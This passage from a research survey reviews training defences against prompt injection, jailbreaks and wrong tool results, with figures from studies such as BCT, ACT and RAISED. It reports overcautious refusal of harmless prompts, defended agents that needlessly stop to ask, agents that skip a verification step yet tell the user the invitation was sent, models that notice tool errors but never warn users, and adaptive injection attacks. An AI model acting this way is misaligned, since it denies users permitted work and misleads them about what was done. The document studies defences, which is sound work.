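Two datasets with the same proportions can also produce different models. *DataRx* (2026) mixed varying amounts of safety data into mathematics training. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. But adding more examples from the safety dataset BeaverTails made models less safe, possibly because many of its examples were noisy. A few examples from another dataset, Aegis, greatly reduced the success rate of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again.

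The wording of the cautious replies matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety examples that state a refusal with examples that only explain what is wrong with the request. Models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests at every dataset size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples. A stock refusal is easier to attach to any suspicious word because, unlike an explanation, it does not have to fit the particular request.

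A dataset divided equally between conflicting and agreeing instructions provides the strongest evidence that a good ratio isn't enough. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, took 7,192 requests with formatting rules in the system message and had another model rewrite half of them to conflict with those rules. For example, one system message asks for at least eight highlighted sections, and the rewritten user message asks for no special formatting. They used reinforcement learning to train four released models to reason about how the two messages relate before answering.

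The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. The first two columns come from IHEval, a benchmark of instructions that agree or conflict. The other columns measure replies to harmless and harmful prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, with a safety policy in the system message.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | Agreeing instructions, accuracy (%) | Conflicting instructions, accuracy (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Harmful prompts answered (%) |
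|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half conflicting, with reasoning | 91.3 | 66.0 | 96.4 | 31.8 |
| No conflicting examples, with reasoning | 91.1 | 53.0 | 98.0 | 41.1 |
| Half conflicting, without reasoning | 88.4 | 62.1 | 12.8 | 0.2 |

Removing the conflicting examples lowered the model's score on conflicting instructions by 13 points and barely improved its other scores, so the model did need them. But when Zheng and colleagues switched off reasoning during training and kept the same balanced data, the model answered only 12.8% of the harmless prompts. Its accuracy scores fell by just three or four points, so they barely reflected this change. The effect was much weaker in the smaller Qwen models, which still answered 77.6% and 92.4% of the harmless prompts. A developer who adopts a data ratio from another project should therefore measure needless refusals again, even if the new model is only a larger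 version of the same one.

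## Training the model to act as if the injection were absent

Balancing a training set is hard partly because the developer has to decide how the model should reply to every example. In consistency training, the model supplies the replies. The developer records what the model does with a clean input, adds an attack to that input, and trains the model to do the same thing. If it summarized an email, it should write the same summary when the email contains an injection. If it looked up a verification code because a tool output pointed to one, it should still look up the code after the attack is added.

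Like consistency training, Meta-SecAlign takes its preferred replies from the model's behaviour on clean input, and SecPO uses that behaviour as its reference. Both methods also train the model away from a rejected reply that obeys the attacker, whereas consistency training usually has no rejected reply. These studies, too, used ordinary released models.

### Ignoring hints and jailbreaks

The method was first developed to keep models from being swayed by answers that users suggest. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and saved its step-by-step reasoning. They then added a user's suggested answer to the questions and fine-tuned the model to give the saved reasoning anyway, without anyone having to mark that reasoning as right or wrong. They chose the suggested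 answers at random, so some were correct. If the suggestions had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested.

Before this bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a user's wrong suggestion made the model 23 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. Afterwards, on kinds of question that the training had not included, the effect was 3 points. A control model trained on its own answers, without the suggestions, still showed an effect of 16 points. The benefit of BCT also carried over to other influences. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the model abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time, down from 50%. But a written argument for a wrong answer still had an effect of 59 points, down from 67. Chua and colleagues suspect that such arguments lead the model to copy faulty steps, which is harder to unlearn than following a bare suggestion.

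In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied BCT to newer models and found that the source of the training replies can matter a lot. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the earlier study, its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own fresh replies, it scored 89.1% and resisted users' wrong suggestions 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%. DPO lowered that resistance to 73.0%. Fresh replies also follow the developer's current rules, so training on them avoids teaching the model the outdated rules in a stored dataset.

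BCT was effective against jailbreaks but made Flash too cautious. The jailbreak success rate on the ClearHarm test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but Flash also answered only 73.1% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, down from 98.1%. The training data probably explains the overcaution. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model had refused the plain request and answered the jailbroken version, so every reply it trained on was a refusal. They expected that adding harmless examples would help but did not test it. Training on IH-Challenge without its harmless cases caused a similar problem.

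### Matching the model's internal state

Consistency training can also work on a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to a reply. In a first test, Irpan and colleagues recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on a clean question and copied them into its run on the same question with a wrong suggestion added. The model then resisted 86% of the suggestions instead of 49%. Activation consistency training (ACT) teaches the model to produce such activations without help, by minimizing

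$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(x_{\text{inj}})[\ell,t]-h_0(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t]\big\|^2.$$

$h[\ell,t]$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Tokens are the small pieces of text that the model reads and writes. The subscript $\theta$ marks the model in training, and the subscript 0 marks its frozen copy. The sum covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, because matching activations at every position made training unstable.

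ACT reduced sycophancy about as well as BCT but was much weaker against jailbreaks. With ACT, jailbreaks on ClearHarm still succeeded against Flash 52.2% of the time, though Flash still answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tests BCT and ACT against prompt injection on five models that write out long reasoning before they reply. BCT has to train on all of that reasoning, but ACT needs only the six or so tokens just before the reasoning, most of which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The training data consisted of 500 examples with injections and 500 ordinary ones.

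Both methods worked well against most static attacks. On Qwen3-8B, for instance, attack success on the SEP benchmark fell from 73.9% to 2.7% with ACT and 4.0% with BCT. Shah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model, and gave it eight attempts per case:

| Model | Attack success, undefended (%) | With BCT (%) | With ACT (%) | MMLU, undefended (%) | With BCT (%) | With ACT (%) |
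|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100.0 | 80.6 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 59.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 94.4 | 59.3 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100.0 | 57.4 | 37.0 | 83.1 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9 | 42.6 | 49.5 | 75.9 | 58.1 | 73.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 69.6 | 68.3 | 67.8 |

ACT resisted attacks better than BCT on four of the five models, but neither method protected Gemma, and even the best result leaves more than a third of cases open to attack. The attacker's only aim was to make the reply begin with "Hacked!", so these figures are weak evidence about attacks with other goals. Both methods also made some models less capable. On ordinary classification tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 72.1% with ACT, and Phi-4's fell from 69.6% to 6.7% with BCT.

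A jailbreak test suggests that the two methods behave differently because an ACT model's refusal may be determined before its reasoning starts. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that favoured the harmful request. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models followed the substituted reasoning.

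### Agents that stop halfway

None of these experiments involved tools, but Dhouib and colleagues designed RAISED for agents. They wanted to correct the fault in the password example, where a defended agent asked its user for a code it could have read itself. They describe eleven tasks of this kind for two models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. None of the tasks contains an attack, and each requires an authorized step that a tool output points to. The original models completed all eleven. They completed none after supervised fine-tuning against injections, and five after SecAlign++, the training recipe behind Meta-SecAlign.

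Sometimes the agent falsely reported success, which is worse than stopping. In one task, a service emails a code that the agent must use before inviting a collaborator. Both defended versions of Gemma skipped the verification and told the user that they had sent the invitation. In another task, the tool for opening a course to students has an instruction to publish the syllabus first. The original model published it, but the SecAlign++ version asked the user whether it should.

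Dhouib and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the fault, so the examples don't show how common it is. Agents also stop like this without any special training. While building AgentDyn, Li and colleagues added a line to the system message telling agents to complete every task without asking for confirmation, because the agents had so often stopped to ask. AgentDyn may therefore understate how often agents would stop without that instruction.

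### Generating the tasks and the attacks

RAISED's remedy is to train on many tasks in which the agent must act on something in a tool's output. A frozen copy of the original model writes these tasks, solves them and writes the attacks, in separate calls that share no memory.

It begins by writing a small simulated world with some data, three to six tools written as Python functions, a user request, and a program that checks whether the request has succeeded. Most tasks need three to eight tool calls, with later calls relying on the results of earlier ones. The instructions steer the model towards situations where defended agents fail. For example, a tool output may reveal a necessary step that the user never mentioned, an error message may contain the corrected target for a second attempt, or an action that looks final may only be pending.

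Some of the helpful guidance is written to sound like an injection, for example as an official-looking notice, so that the agent can't tell the two apart by tone alone. Other tasks leave out a value that only the user knows, so the training also includes cases where the agent should stop and ask.

The frozen model then tries to complete the request with the tools. Dhouib and colleagues keep a task that involves changing something only if the check fails before the attempt and passes afterward. This removes tasks that were already complete or that the model couldn't do.

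For each successful run, another model call writes injections and chooses where to put them in the tool outputs. This call is given the output and the attacker's goal, but not the user's request. If the attack needs an extra tool, that tool is also available in the clean version, so the model can't detect the attack from the tool's presence. The process continues until there are 10,000 successful runs for each model.

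### Matching the frozen model's probabilities

At every token that the frozen model wrote in a successful run, Dhouib and colleagues store its probabilities for the 256 most likely next tokens and combine the rest into a single remainder. The student, a second copy of the model, then reads the same history, half the time with the injections added. Self-distillation trains it to reproduce the stored probabilities in both cases, by minimizing

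$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i')\big),\qquad h_i'\in\{h_i,\tilde h_i\}.$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is a run, $q_i$ is the frozen model's distribution at token $i$, and $p_\theta$ is the student's. The student's history $h_i'$ is either the clean history $h_i$ or the injected history $\tilde h_i$.

Suppose that in the password task the frozen model gives a probability of 0.9 to looking up the code and 0.1 to everything else. The student reads the history with an injection and gives 0.3 to looking up the code. Treating this as a single choice between two outcomes, the loss is

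$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7}\approx 0.99-0.19\approx 0.79\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Training raises the student's probability of looking up the code, with a force proportional to the gap of 0.6 between the two probabilities. The force disappears when the student reaches 0.9. If the student overshoots to 0.99, the loss is about 0.14 nats and training pushes the probability back down. BCT would treat the saved action as certain and keep pushing towards 1, and DPO would keep widening the gap between the preferred and rejected replies.

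The helpful message about the code appears in both versions of the history, so the student can't do well by ignoring all tool outputs. It has to ignore the injection and still act on the message.

### Drift on harmless inputs

Dhouib and colleagues measured how much three training methods change Gemma when its input contains no injection. All three methods trained on the same tool-use runs with the same injections. The researchers asked the original model 500 science, trivia and school mathematics questions that it could already answer. They then fed its answers to each trained version, token by token, and measured how far that version's predictions had moved from the original's.

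| Training method | Drift after 5,000 examples (nats per token) | Drift after 10,000 examples (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |

After self-distillation on 5,000 examples, the model's most likely next token matched the original's 99.3% of the time. Self-distillation has an advantage on this test because it minimizes the same kind of difference that is being measured, but the test questions were quite unlike its training data. Drift isn't necessarily harmful, and the experiment doesn't connect it to any loss of ability.

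DPO drifts because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of two replies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the log-probability of a good summary falls from −20 to −30 while that of the attacker's answer falls from −25 to −60. The difference grows from 5 to 30, so the loss improves even though the model is now less likely to write the summary.

### Results on agent tasks

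The main results, averaged over three training runs for each defence, are:

| Model | AgentDojo benign utility (%) | AgentDojo utility under attack (%) | AgentDojo attack success (%) | AgentDyn benign utility (%) | AgentDyn utility under attack (%) | AgentDyn attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, undefended | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Gemma with SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
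| Gemma with RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron, undefended | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron with SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 47.7 | 4.0 | 22.2 | 20.7 | 7.8 |
| Nemotron with RAISED | 50.2 | 46.4 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 25.4 | 1.9 |

On Gemma, the two defences are about equally secure, but on AgentDyn, which includes helpful third-party instructions, SecAlign++ loses about ten of the 60 tasks and RAISED loses only one. On Nemotron, utility is closer and RAISED's advantage is mainly in security, partly because SecAlign++'s training was stopped early. Doubling that training lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but also cut Nemotron's score on a programming test from 64.6% to 13.4%.

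SecAlign++ improved Gemma's score on WorkBench, a set of office tasks without attacks, from 55.9% to 66.0%, compared with 61.5% for RAISED. The damage on AgentDyn was therefore not a general loss of skill with tools, which fits the explanation that the agent had become reluctant to act on tool guidance.

In 88 AgentDojo cases, Dhouib and colleagues also measured how far each Gemma version's predictions on the injected input were from the original model's predictions on the clean input. The average distance was 0.338 nats for the original model, 0.062 for SecAlign++ and 0.011 for RAISED. RAISED also halved the injection's peak effect on Gemma's activations, although it trains only on output probabilities. Matching outputs doesn't always bring activations closer together. When Irpan and colleagues used BCT on a smaller Gemma model, the activations for clean and altered prompts moved further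 apart.

#### The objective and the data

RAISED changes both the loss and the training data, so Dhouib and colleagues tested the two separately on Gemma. To make comparison data, they inserted unrelated instructions into the tool outputs of Glaive, an existing dataset of tool-use conversations.

| Data | Objective | AgentDojo benign utility (%) | AgentDojo attack success (%) | AgentDyn benign utility (%) | AgentDyn attack success (%) |
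|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive | Supervised fine-tuning | 73.2 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1 | 1.8 | 48.6 | 2.3 |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1 | 1.1 | 55.5 | 2.1 |
| Self-generated | DPO | 82.2 | 1.0 | 55.6 | 1.6 |
| Self-generated | Self-distillation | 83.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

Switching from DPO to self-distillation on the Glaive data raises the AgentDyn score by about seven points, and keeping DPO but switching to self-generated data raises it by about the same amount. On the self-generated data, self-distillation beats DPO by 4.4 points, which is fewer than three tasks, and scores varied by almost that much between training runs. The advantage of self-distillation is therefore clearer on the poorer Glaive data.

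When Dhouib and colleagues kept the self-generated data but stopped steering it towards particular situations, AgentDyn utility fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, close to the Glaive result. Most of the data's value seems to have come from the choice of situations, and less from the model generating the data itself. Dhouib and colleagues did not try supervised fine-tuning on the self-generated runs, which would amount to BCT for agents and show how much training on the full probabilities adds over training on a single saved reply.

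#### Why SecAlign++ hurt Gemma but not Qwen

Chen and colleagues found no such loss in the SecPO experiments, where the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B completed three more tasks on AgentDyn than the original.

The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Chen and colleagues used nearly four times as many training pairs as Dhouib and colleagues used for SecAlign++, and a learning rate eight times as high, which one would expect to do more damage. Dhouib and colleagues also applied their own version of SecAlign++ to another Qwen model, Qwen3.8-27B, and its AgentDyn utility rose slightly, from 66.7% to 70.0%. These gains amount to two or three tasks and could be due to chance, but Gemma's loss of ten tasks is too large and too consistent across runs to be explained that way.

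The explanation therefore probably lies in the models. Undefended Gemma obeyed 53.4% of AgentDyn's attacks, compared with 22.0% for Qwen3.6-27B and 4.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. If the Qwen models were already better at telling planted instructions from helpful ones, the training had less behaviour to change. Gemma may have become safer partly by trusting all tool guidance less. But the Qwen models are more than twice as large as Gemma, and the experiments can't separate the effect of size from that of the other differences. Running the same recipe on a larger Gemma model would help separate them.

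### What the clean input leaves out

The attacks on RAISED were all static. Dhouib and colleagues tried to train PISmith's attacker against their models, but in most runs it never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of security, because good results on static attacks may not carry over to adaptive ones. SecAlign++ looks almost as safe as RAISED on static attacks against Gemma, but Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually succeed against both Meta-SecAlign and a distillation method trained without searched attacks.

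A model that behaves exactly as if an injection were absent will never mention it. The target reply is based on a clean email, so it contains no warning, and the user doesn't learn that someone tried to steal their data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that SecAlign's training suppressed a model's ability to report suspicious content. The paper didn't test RAISED, but RAISED's objective does no more to encourage warnings. A developer who wants warnings would have to add them to the target replies or use a separate detector.

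The main limitation is that the student copies the frozen model's mistakes. If the frozen model chooses the wrong tool on a clean input, the loss trains the student to choose it too. Irpan and colleagues similarly note that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe. They removed examples in which the model behaved badly on the clean prompt, and RAISED's success check also discards failed tasks.

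These filters don't help with false information that was already in the clean input, such as the outdated search result about the German chancellor. If the frozen model repeats the wrong name with a probability of 0.9, the student's target is also 0.9. A student that matched its targets perfectly would adopt wrong search results as often as the frozen model does. RAISED's simulated worlds also give the student little practice in doubting search results, because the tools read from the same data that the success check inspects and should rarely return anything false. Distillation can also reduce belief in wrong tool results, but it needs a teacher that gets the answer right.

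## Teaching models to doubt wrong tool results

A model can often reject a planted instruction just by knowing where the instruction came from. But it has to judge whether a search result is true, because a false result contains no command, comes from a source the user wants the model to rely on, and can look exactly like a true one.

The right judgment also depends on how much the model already knows. Suppose a model's own answers to some kind of question are right with probability $c$, a tool's answers are right with probability $t$, and on one question the two disagree. If they make mistakes independently and only one of them is wrong this time, the log-odds in favour of the tool are

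$$\log\frac{t}{1-t}-\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

When a model and a tool disagree, the model should side with whichever is more reliable. If the tool is right 95% of the time and the model 90%, the model should accept the tool's result, which will be right in about 68% of such disagreements. A model that is right 99% of the time should keep its own answer. So a training example that teaches one model good judgment may teach another to reject results from a tool that is more reliable than it is.

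*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that existing methods mostly decide whether to favour the retrieved text or the model's memory before seeing the question. On a benchmark that changed only the retrieved text, each method did well when the text was right or when it was wrong, but not in both cases. Checking whether every retrieved statement is true wouldn't be enough either. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added entirely factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 pairings of a model and a benchmark, and by up to 17.3 points.

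### How often models adopt wrong results

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this fault in September 2026, on 14 ordinary released models with three tools. With web search, the models answered 418 factual questions after an editing model had rewritten the search results to support a wrong answer, one that had once been right or was easy to confuse with the right one. With a sub-agent, a second model that reads a document and reports back, the models summarized papers and novels. Each report contained one false headline claim, such as that the Transformer, a network design built on a mechanism called attention, used convolution instead. With a code executor, the models solved 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number the program printed by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

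They also tried other errors: an unrelated search answer (such as "11" for the German chancellor), a false claim added to an otherwise accurate report, and arithmetic results wrong by a factor of up to 101. The averages over the 14 models were:

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool (%) | Adoption, plausible error (%) | Override, plausible error (%) | Adoption, other error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
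| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 | 12.6 |
| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 27.3 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 | 24.5 |

Arithmetic provides the clearest evidence of overtrust, because the answers never change and the models could usually work them out. The four GPT models solved 85–94% of the problems unaided, yet adopted the tool's wrong output on 49–60% of the ones they could solve. Models adopted only 14.7% of results with the wrong sign, compared with 56.3% of wrong results with the right sign. In the search test, models also abandoned correct answers about facts that never change. All 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after receiving corrupted results.

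Stronger models also adopted wrong tool results. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted about half of the wrong answers, and they adopted 35–40% on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Resistance to one tool's errors also doesn't reliably predict resistance to another's. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the wrong arithmetic results but 67.7% of the wrong search results.

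Errors compound when a task needs two tools. In 54 tasks that combined a fact with a calculation, six models averaged over 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct results. When both tools returned wrong results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with the sub-agent and code executor, and to 19.8% with search and the code executor.

### Doubts that never reach the user

The models often had the information they needed. Yang and colleagues examined the 355 runs in which the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering adopted a wrong arithmetic result. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and contained the correct value in 73.0%, but none of its final answers warned the user. A larger Qwen model mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of 173 such runs and warned the user in 12.

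Across all models, 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that repeated an error included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which included one in about half of its search answers. Without that model, the rate is 1.5%.

The conflict figures probably overstate real doubt somewhat, because they include remarks about rounding and formatting. Cases where the correct value appears in the reasoning are stronger evidence. The instructions told the models to use the executor and to finish with a single answer line, which may have made reporting the tool's output seem like part of the job. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model will act on an error it has spotted, so training has to teach that step as well.

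### Four training methods, little improvement

Yang and colleagues next tried to correct the fault by training three of the open models. They built training questions from PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure things, and from collections of facts that change over time. They wrote synthetic search results for these questions. After training, they tested each model on the original 418 search questions, once with correct results and once with plausible errors.

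| Training | Qwen3-30B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-30B adoption (%) | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy (%) | GPT-OSS-20B adoption (%) | Gemma-4-31B accuracy (%) | Gemma-4-31B adoption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 83.1 | 94.5 | 68.8 | 95.5 | 67.2 |
| Supervised, correct results only | 91.6 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 80.9 | 88.3 | 61.2 |
| Supervised, with recovery examples | 90.7 | 78.6 | 85.6 | 78.6 | 91.9 | 71.6 |
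| DPO | 91.1 | 78.4 | 93.8 | 67.4 | 95.2 | 66.1 |
| GRPO | 92.1 | 80.6 | 94.7 | 71.3 | 95.5 | 68.1 |

Accuracy here is the share of right answers when the search results are correct.

#### Supervised fine-tuning

The basic version used 194 runs in which Qwen3-30B had received correct results and answered correctly. The recovery version added 64 runs in which it had resisted a wrong result. Both versions lowered the accuracy of all three models, and GPT-OSS-20B also became much more credulous.

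GPT-OSS and Gemma were trained to imitate another model's runs, which may explain some of the damage. Irpan and colleagues saw a similar loss of ability when they trained Gemini on GPT-3.5's replies. Runs in which Qwen relies on its memory are also poor training data for a model that doesn't know the same facts.

The two versions are a small test of the idea that always-reliable tools make models too trusting. Adding the recovery examples lowered adoption by two or three points in Qwen and GPT-OSS, which fits the idea, but raised it by about ten points in Gemma.

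#### Preference optimization

For DPO, the researchers built 327 pairs of replies to the same corrupted result and marked the one that resisted it as preferred. DPO was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models. Its largest reduction was 4.7 points, for Qwen3-30B, which also lost 1.7 points of accuracy. If a lost correct answer is as bad as an adopted wrong one, this trade-off is worthwhile only when more than about 27% of search results are wrong. For GPT-OSS and Gemma, the 95% confidence intervals include zero change.

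#### Reinforcement learning

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Yang and colleagues trained three models this way on 452 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted set of results, and rewarded right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0. Accuracy hardly changed. Adoption fell by 2.5 points for Qwen and rose slightly for the other two, but all these changes could be due to chance.

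#### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, unlike in RAISED, the student writes the answers itself and is trained to match a teacher's probabilities on them. The researchers tried this on the smaller Gemma-4-12B, with corrupted tool results in 10%, 25% or 80% of the training examples. Adoption of wrong results rose from 79.1% to between 80.6% and 82.2%, and accuracy when the tool results were correct fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%.

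These models also encountered far fewer of the planted errors. The original saw the wrong answer in its search results on 359 of the 418 questions, but the model trained with 80% corruption saw it on only 91. The adoption rate rightly excludes questions where the model never saw the wrong answer. Measured over all 418 questions, adoption would appear to fall from 68% to 18% because the trained model saw fewer errors. It probably saw fewer because training always started after a search result had arrived, so the student never practised searching.

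### What the weak results show

Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the small scale they tested. SecPO's training against injections used nearly 60 times as many pairs as this DPO run. Yet 194 examples were enough to lower GPT-OSS's accuracy by 11 points, so the training was strong enough to change the models, but not in the intended way.

The synthetic data may be part of the problem, since a model can learn to recognize the style of invented search results instead of evaluating their content. The test was also noisy. Untrained GPT-OSS adopted 81.4% of wrong search results in the main study but 68.8% in the rerun used as the baseline for training, and this 12.6-point gap is larger than any training effect in the table.

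GRPO also probably had few correct answers to learn from. If each answer to a corrupted prompt had a 17% chance of avoiding the error, as Qwen's adoption rate suggests, all four answers in a group would be wrong about 47% of the time. Such a group has no above-average answer, so the model learns nothing from it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites theoretical work implying that the difficulty of finding a good response in reinforcement learning depends on how often the untrained model already produces one.

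Rewarding only the final answer may also give the model too little guidance. *Contextual Drag* (2026) compares GRPO with targeted supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, with a faulty draft in the prompt. GRPO helped less, plausibly because the reward gave the model no example of how to discard the draft and start again. But supervised training did worst in the search experiments, so the form of the reward can't be the whole explanation.

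Better post-training might achieve more. In the main study, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B adopted 63.1% of the wrong search results, compared with 81.9% for the ordinary version, and a larger pair of Qwen models differed by almost as much. The two versions went through different post-training. The gap between them is about four times the improvement from DPO, though some of it may come from longer reasoning.

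### Training that worked better

Researchers were already training models on conflicts between retrieved text and memory in 2024, when *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) proposed a form of DPO for the purpose. A method called Knowledgeable-R1, described in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), deals directly with GRPO's shortage of good answers. The model answers each question several times with the retrieved text and several times without it. Training then treats the answers from memory as possible replies to the prompt that includes the text, and compares all the answers in one pool. An answer from memory with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

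$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(U)}{\operatorname{std}(U)+\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the set of rewards in the pool and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely.

Suppose the retrieved text is false, all four answers that used it are wrong, and three of the four answers from memory are right. Ordinary GRPO would compare only the four wrong answers, whose equal rewards provide no training signal. When all eight are pooled, the mean reward is 0.375 and each right answer has an advantage of about 1.3, so the model learns to give the right answer despite the false text. If the text is accurate and the memory wrong, the answers that used the text get the higher advantage. Because retrieved text is usually helpful in training, this could gradually eliminate answers from memory. The method therefore also shrinks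 the penalty on those answers when they score worse.

When given deliberately false passages, a model trained with Knowledgeable-R1 answered 37.3% of questions correctly, compared with 19.7% for ordinary GRPO and 8.1% for the untrained model. The untrained model scored 25.8% with no passage, so the GRPO model did worse with false passages than the untrained model did without retrieval. Knowledgeable-R1 exceeded that score, perhaps because it also trains the model to answer from memory. The paper reports no loss when the passages were fully accurate. However, the models read passages placed in the prompt and didn't choose what to search for.

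#### When the false claim appears eight times

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained agents that search for themselves. They added reworded copies of one false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the right answer in place. Eight copies overturned 58–73% of the answers that the agents had previously got right.

The problem was mostly in how the agents searched. The copies filled the top search results, and the agents stopped looking. Agents that never retrieved the original passage were misled by eight copies 70–85% of the time, compared with 25–34% for those that did. Reinforcement learning on a clean collection made the agent Search-R1 slightly worse, with 66% of cases misled, up from 61% for the model it started from. This gives some support to the suspicion that training with reliable tools makes models too trusting.

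EchoSpec's training data includes worlds where the repeated claim is false, worlds where it is true, and worlds where the original passage has changed or disappeared. True and false claims are worded the same except for the answer, so the agent can't learn to distrust a style or a large number of copies. The agents first get supervised training on runs by a larger model that had hints about where to look, because untrained agents rarely searched past the copies.

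Then comes reinforcement learning. A right answer backed by the original passage earns 1, and so does declining to answer when the passage is missing. Declining an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. If an answer backed by the passage is right with probability $p$, giving it pays on average when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

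With $\lambda=1$, the agent should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. The usual reward, which scores only whether the answer matches, corresponds to $\lambda=0$, so any guess is worth making. Qwen2.5-7B declined 47% of questions with missing evidence before training on that reward, and only 3–14% within 100 steps of training.

Yang, Zeng and Li leave out the step in standard GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within each group, because it would cancel the effect of the penalty $\lambda$. Take a group in which two answers decline and two are wrong. The rewards are 0, 0, $-\lambda$ and $-\lambda$, and once GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, they become 1, 1, −1 and −1 whatever $\lambda$ is. Even with $\lambda$ at 0.1, an agent trained with standard GRPO learned to decline 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

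The finished agents gave in to eight copies in 29–31% of cases, 30–44 percentage points less often than seven released search agents built on the same Qwen model. Results were similar with search engines the agents had never trained on. The agents still found the original passage only 26–27% of the time, though that was almost four times as often as before.

#### Corrupted training can also overcorrect

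Simply adding errors to the training environment is riskier. *SOAR* (2026) reports that corrupted search data made existing agents distrust outside sources and rely on memory instead. Search-R1's rate of fabricated evidence rose from 16.1% to 18.2%, while the paper's own method, which gives credit according to the source of an answer, limited the rise to 0.3 points. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026), by contrast, found that agents trained with imperfect tools also improved when the tools worked properly.

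The risk of teaching a model to doubt tool results probably depends on the kind of error. *PALADIN* (2025) trains agents to recover from timeouts, malformed output and similar failures, which are usually visible. An agent loses nothing by retrying after a timeout, but it may discard the right answer if it doubts a plausible search result.

### Prompts, labels and steering

The prompts tested by Yang and colleagues did at least as well as their training. When search results were correct, telling models to compare them with their own knowledge barely changed the average accuracy of five of the six models, which went from 94.9% to 94.8%. Qwen3-30B dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%, apparently because it searched less, and this drop caused almost all of the accuracy loss that made the instruction look harmful in the earlier calculation.

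With the code executor, the instructions to compare and to verify both reduced adoption from about 40% to about 30% without lowering accuracy. With the sub-agent, comparing reduced adoption from 39.0% to 29.3% but lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Verifying reduced adoption only to 35.2% but didn't lower accuracy. A third prompt, asking models to disclose conflicts to the user, had little effect on adoption.

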